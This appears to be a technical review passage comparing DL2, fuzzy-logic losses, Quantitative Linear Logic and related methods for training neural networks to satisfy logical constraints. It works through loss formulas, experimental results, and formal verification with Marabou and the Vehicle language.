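Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, showed that an extended DL2 can form a residuated lattice, a structure that logicians use to study many non-classical logics. They consider DL2 one of the two most promising candidates for combining good algebraic properties, useful gradients and a proof system. Their extension adds connectives that take the larger or smaller loss, and a new rule for if-then. The loss for "if A then B" becomes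 max(b − a, 0), the amount by which B's violation exceeds A's. If A misses by 1 and B by 5, the loss is 4, although the rule holds in ordinary logic because A is false. The new if-then therefore breaks Theorem 1. Their proof system also leaves out DL2's product, because it does not pair with addition in the way the system requires, so these results offer little reassurance about the connective that causes most of the trouble in training.

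### A loss with a meaning above zero

Capucci and colleagues want an "adequate" loss, one that is low exactly when the network satisfies the constraint well. To get one, they replace DL2 with Quantitative Linear Logic, a family of logics in which a proof has a numerical degree of validity. It builds on linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption, so "A and A" need not mean the same as A.

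Each logic in the family has a hardness h, and the losses are

- "A and B": (1/h) × log(e^(ha) + e^(hb))
- "A or B": −(1/h) × log(e^(−ha) + e^(−hb))

These are smooth versions of the larger and the smaller loss, and they approach the exact values as h grows. With h = 1, if A has a loss of 2 and B has a loss of 3, "A or B" has a loss of about 1.69, compared with 6 in DL2. The weaker constraint, "A or B", now has a lower loss than "A and B".

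Capucci and colleagues define the degree to which a network satisfies a constraint as e^(−loss), so lowering the loss raises the degree of satisfaction by definition. They prove that this equals the degree to which the constraint can be proved in their logic from the network's outputs, which gives every value of the loss a logical meaning. However, the theorem connects the loss to provability in a new logic and does not show that a low loss makes the original yes-or-no constraint true.

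Capucci and colleagues note that their translation gives up idempotence. The loss of "A and A" exceeds that of A by (log 2)/h, which is about 0.69 when h = 1 and 0.07 when h = 10. This is milder than DL2's doubling when losses are large, but it also means that the sign of the loss no longer reliably separates true from false. In their implementation, t ≤ t' has the loss t − t', which is negative when t is less than t'. If h = 1, joining two comparisons that each hold by 0.1 with "and" gives a loss of about 0.59, which wrongly indicates a violation. The opposite error occurs with "or", where two comparisons that each fail by 0.1 have a combined loss of about −0.59. Capucci and colleagues suggest using a finite h for training and an infinite one for testing, where zero again separates true from false.

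The new "or" also still favours the easier option. With losses of 0.1 and 0.9, the optimiser pushes about 2.2 times as hard on the easier option as on the other when h = 1, and nearly 3,000 times as hard when h = 10. In DL2 the ratio is nine. Raising h to make the logic more exact therefore strengthens the bias towards the easier option.

The theory does not yet cover a "for all" over a continuous region. As in DL2, a separate search has to supply the counterexample.

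## How does DL2 compare with other ways of training under constraints?

DL2 and Quantitative Linear Logic both add a constraint loss to the ordinary loss without changing the network's design. Other methods measure violations differently, build the constraint into the network, or train on a bound for the worst case.

| Method | What it can express | Main cost | Guarantee after training |
|---|---|---|---|
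| DL2 | Comparisons between differentiable terms, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | A search for counterexamples, if the constraint covers a region | None |
| Fuzzy-logic losses | Much the same, once the user adds a rule for comparisons | The same search | None |
| Semantic loss | True-or-false statements about a network's outputs | Can grow exponentially with the size of the rule | None |
| Constraint layers | Relations among the outputs for a single input | Extra computation at every prediction | The outputs always obey the rule |
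| Certified training | Properties of a region for which a program can compute a bound | Slower training and usually lower prediction accuracy | A proof wherever the bound is tight enough |

### Fuzzy-logic losses

Fuzzy logics represent true as 1, so the loss is 1 minus the truth value of the whole constraint. They differ in how they combine truth values. For "a and b", Gödel logic takes the smaller value, Reichenbach logic multiplies the two, and Łukasiewicz logic takes a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative.

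Fischer and colleagues argue against Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system that uses the Łukasiewicz "and". In their example, two numbers between 0 and 1, x₀ and x₁, must both equal 1, and the search starts at (0.2, 0.2). They give the loss in Probabilistic Soft Logic as max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). Its gradient at the starting point is (0, 0), so the search cannot move. DL2's loss is |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which has a gradient of (−1, −1) there, so gradient descent raises both numbers.

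The formula given for Probabilistic Soft Logic in the DL2 paper appears to be a truth value, because it equals 1 at (1, 1), where the constraint holds, so the loss should be 1 minus this formula. The correction doesn't help Probabilistic Soft Logic, since the gradient is still zero wherever x₀ + x₁ is less than 1, which covers half of the possible pairs of values.

But the problem in this example comes from the Łukasiewicz "and", and other fuzzy logics can avoid it. With Reichenbach logic, the loss is 1 − x₀x₁ and its gradient at (0.2, 0.2) is (−0.2, −0.2), which points in the same direction as DL2's but is a fifth as large.

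### Semantic loss and constraint layers

Semantic loss treats a network's outputs as independent probabilities, computes the probability that the rule holds, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a network gives "shark" a probability of 0.6 and "trout" 0.3, and the rule is that exactly one of them is present. The rule holds with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so the loss is about 0.62. Logically equivalent rules have the same probability and therefore the same loss, whereas DL2's loss depends on how the user writes the rule.

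That probability is hard to compute because a direct calculation goes through every combination of true and false: 4 for two outputs and over a million for twenty. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen note that semantic loss makes larger problems feasible by first compiling the rule into a more convenient form. They also found semantic loss similar to fuzzy losses that multiply truth values, and expect it to share many of those losses' practical problems. Fischer and colleagues object that semantic loss covers only output probabilities, so it cannot express a Lipschitz constraint or a rule for a network that predicts a quantity.

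All these losses only discourage violations, whereas a constraint layer at the end of the network makes them impossible. For "every shark is a fish", the layer could replace the fish score with the larger of the fish and shark scores. The rule then holds even for inputs unlike the training data. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) lists several such layers, including some that can handle rules whose permitted outputs form separate regions, as rules containing "or" often do.

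A layer of this kind works on the outputs for one input at a time, so it cannot enforce robustness, which compares outputs at neighbouring inputs. It also doesn't guarantee correct answers, since a network that labels every shark as a trout can still obey the rule. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Márquez-Neila and colleagues in which hard constraints had no empirical advantage over soft ones. That finding matters less to a user who needs the rule to hold every time. The two approaches can also be combined by using a constraint loss to train a network that has a constraint layer.

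### A controlled comparison of the logics

Flinkow and colleagues published the main controlled comparison of DL2 and fuzzy logics in *Science of Computer Programming* in 2025. They trained with every logic using the same counterexample search, a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, and the same automatic method for balancing the two losses. Each pair in the table gives prediction accuracy followed by constraint accuracy under attack. The last column shows the fuzzy logic with the highest product of the two accuracies.

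| Constraint | Baseline | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable output, MNIST | 99.17% / 0.02% | 92.97% / 80.82% | 91.02% / 93.47% |
| Stable output, Fashion-MNIST | 89.79% / 0.02% | 79.22% / 58.14% | 75.23% / 86.89% |
| Groups of German traffic signs | 98.66% / 63.61% | 98.27% / 88.61% | Łukasiewicz: 98.05% / 94.21% |
| Even and odd digits, MNIST | 91.43% / 25.18% | 91.50% / 72.39% | Reichenbach: 91.10% / 99.94% |
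| Similar classes, CIFAR-10 | 62.83% / 36.96% | 65.54% / 61.69% | Gödel: 58.94% / 86.08% |

(For CIFAR-10, Flinkow and colleagues highlight another fuzzy logic, Goguen, but by their own criterion Gödel logic did better.)

DL2 improved constraint accuracy on all five tasks, but on each task at least one fuzzy logic improved it more. DL2 was better at preserving prediction accuracy. The CIFAR-10 constraint contains rules such as "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, dog must be at least as probable as frog". Five of the seven fuzzy logics reduced prediction accuracy to below 19% (random guessing gets 10%). Their networks satisfied the rules by giving the correct class a low probability, which is called shortcut satisfaction. DL2 raised prediction accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage points.

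The even-and-odd result shows how a shortcut can produce an excellent score. One half of the constraint applies only if the even digits have a combined probability of at least 0.6, and the other half only if the odd digits do. With Reichenbach logic, one half applied to every test image and the other to none, so the network always gave the same group at least 60% of the probability. Prediction accuracy hardly fell, because the correct digit could still be the most probable single digit. DL2's network was also lopsided, with one half of the constraint applying to 83% of images and the other to 9%, although about half of the digits are even.

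The logics with good theoretical properties did not give the best results. On the traffic signs, the only two logics with shadow-lifting, DL2 and Reichenbach logic, had the lowest constraint accuracies. Łukasiewicz logic had the highest, despite the flat region that Fischer and colleagues criticised. Reichenbach logic was also the only one whose if-then closely followed both standard patterns of inference, from A to B and from "not B" to "not A", yet its prediction accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.06%. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong slopes matter more than these properties. They don't report the variation between repeated runs, so the traffic-sign ranking is weak evidence, but the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is too large to dismiss.

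Their analysis of DL2's if-then rule seems to contain a mistake. They compute the loss of "not A" as 1 minus the loss of A, and conclude that DL2 can never push the "if" part towards false. DL2 instead negates the comparison inside A, and the resulting loss does push in that direction.

Because results depend heavily on λ, the weight of the constraint loss, Flinkow and colleagues used GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training so that the constraint loss and the prediction loss improve at similar rates. GradNorm can fail when one task is too easy. In a 2024 version of their study, the constraint weight fell below zero on MNIST, which rewards the network for violating the constraint, and constraint accuracy dropped sharply some time later.

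Other experimental choices matter as much. The 2024 version tested the traffic-sign rule on a different network and let each pixel change by up to 0.6, while the published version allowed about 0.06. DL2 reduced prediction accuracy on that rule from 56.73% to 31.92% in the 2024 version, but by less than half a percentage point in the published version.

### Can a verifier prove that the constraint holds?

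Flinkow and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with Marabou, a verifier that finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. They had trained the networks to keep the correct class's logit at 3 or more when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. They ran Marabou for up to 30 seconds on each of 500 test images. The table shows the number of images for which Marabou proved that the constraint holds, out of those it finished in time.

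| Largest pixel change | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 of 391 | 495 of 496 | 498 of 499 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 444 | 384 of 413 | 368 of 397 |
| 0.3 | 0 of 500 | 183 of 331 | 157 of 301 |
| 0.4 | 0 of 500 | 73 of 356 | 27 of 293 |

Training with either logic clearly made the constraint easier to prove. But at 0.4, the DL2 network's constraint accuracy under attack was 100%, while Marabou found counterexamples for 283 of the 500 images. The attack had missed all of them. (Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold on the raw logit is a weak test.)

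The way they set up the attack probably explains part of this. DL2's original adversary minimises the loss of the negated constraint, which here is the amount by which the logit exceeds 3. That loss has a slope wherever the constraint holds, so the adversary can follow it towards a violation. Flinkow and colleagues instead maximise the loss of the constraint itself, which is zero wherever the constraint holds, so an attack that starts there has no slope to follow. The two searches have the same goal but different slopes under DL2's loss, although Flinkow and colleagues' 2024 version calls them equivalent.

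DL2 did worse on a task with photographs of dice in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, a 2025 poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan. The network predicts which faces of the die are visible, and the constraint is that it must not predict two opposite faces together, even after small changes to the pixels. On the 69 test images, the network trained with DL2 had a prediction accuracy of 91.3% and a constraint accuracy under attack of 37.7%, and Marabou verified 0 of 49 cases. With the researchers' own logic, prediction accuracy was the same, constraint accuracy was 100%, and Marabou verified 66 of 66 cases. The totals of 49 and 66 are presumably the cases that Marabou finished in time, as in the MNIST experiment.

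Their logic smooths the sharp corner in DL2's loss for t ≤ t' and, for "or", replaces DL2's product of the two losses with a smooth approximation of the smaller one. This gives better gradients, but zero loss no longer corresponds exactly to the constraint being true.

Even with a good attack, training would not prove that the constraint holds throughout the region. The loss at the worst point the attack finds is a lower bound on the worst loss in the region, so reducing it may leave a worse point unchanged. Certified training instead computes an upper bound and reduces that. A simple way to compute this bound is to pass ranges through the network in place of single values. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If every value in the network's final range satisfies the constraint, the constraint holds for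 every input in the region.

However, the ranges can be much too wide. For a − a, the same method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the bound may fail to prove a constraint that holds. Certified training favours networks with tight bounds, which usually makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. Flinkow and colleagues plan to try certified training next. They also point out that proving a constraint around each of the 10,000 MNIST test images would guarantee nothing about a new image.

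### DL2 against Quantitative Linear Logic

In a 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues compared Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) with DL2, four fuzzy logics and STL, the logic designed by Varnai and Dimarogonas. They trained each small network five times and ran Marabou on a random subset of the test images, again with 30 seconds per image. The table shows the percentage of cases that Marabou proved, as a mean and standard deviation over the five runs. QLL has a hardness of 5 throughout, and STL uses the equivalent setting.

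| Constraint | Baseline | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct logit above a threshold, MNIST | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| Correct logit the largest, MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Clothing and footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
| Never two opposite faces, dice | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 69.7 ± 17.4 |
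| Exactly one of each opposite pair, dice | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

QLL beat DL2 on every constraint, and its prediction accuracy was at most 1.7 percentage points lower. STL matched QLL exactly on the threshold constraint. On the rule against two opposite faces, the best settings of these two logics reached 82.4% and 82.9%. Flinkow and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that QLL also beat every other logic on every constraint.

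The tie on the threshold constraint helps to explain where the improvement comes from. That constraint is a single comparison, with no "and" or "or". QLL and STL both give t ≤ t' the loss t − t', and DL2 uses the same loss but stops it at zero. Letting the loss go negative was therefore enough to raise the proved share from 24.2% to 93.4%, without the new connectives. A loss that can go negative keeps falling as the margin widens, even after the constraint holds, so training still favors a wider margin and the attack still has a gradient to follow. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the DL2 networks, constraint accuracy was 100% using DL2's loss but 62.7% using QLL's.

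DL2's original adversary would also have had a gradient to follow, so these figures may understate what DL2 can do. A user could also get some of the extra margin by training with a stricter threshold than the one to be proved.

The clothing and footwear constraint is better evidence for QLL's connectives because it joins several comparisons with "and". It requires the correct logit for a piece of clothing to be at least as large as every footwear logit, and vice versa. QLL reached 87.2% on this constraint, while STL did no better than DL2, even though STL's loss can also go negative.

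Results vary widely between runs, and every logic used the same fixed, untuned rule for balancing the losses. Because that balance matters so much, another setting could change the gaps between logics. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative.

### Controllers and the Vehicle language

Constraint losses may be more useful for controllers than for image classifiers. A controller often has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, so a single region can cover every situation that matters and a single proof can cover that region. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, built a training tool for such cases, in which the user sets a lower and an upper limit for each input and chooses DL2 or another logic for the rule on the outputs. (Their overview of the logics accidentally swaps DL2's formulas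 for "and" and "or".)

One application is a glider drone that should follow a straight line. The 2025 poster gives results for the rule that the drone must pitch up if it is just above the line and pitching down fast. When the network was trained without this rule, its constraint accuracy under attack was 0%. DL2 raised this to 95.3% and a fuzzy logic raised it to 92.2%, but both more than tripled the network's prediction error.

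Training, verification and any proof about the whole system normally need separate versions of the constraint, and someone has to check whether they all mean the same thing. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language that removes this step. The user writes one specification, and Vehicle compiles it into a loss for training, as DL2 does, and into queries for a verifier. It can then export the verified result to a proof assistant, a program like Coq.

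Their example is a car that must stay on a road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind, with a sensor that can be wrong by 0.25 metres. They prove in the proof assistant Agda that the car never leaves the road if the controller satisfies one condition. Whenever the current and previous sensor readings, x and y, are both within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller's output plus 2x − y must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The controller is a neural network whose inputs are rescaled to between 0 and 1, but the user writes the condition in metres and Vehicle converts it. A verifier then checks the condition for the trained network, which completes the proof for the car. The latest account of the language, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), lets users export the specification to their preferred proof assistant.
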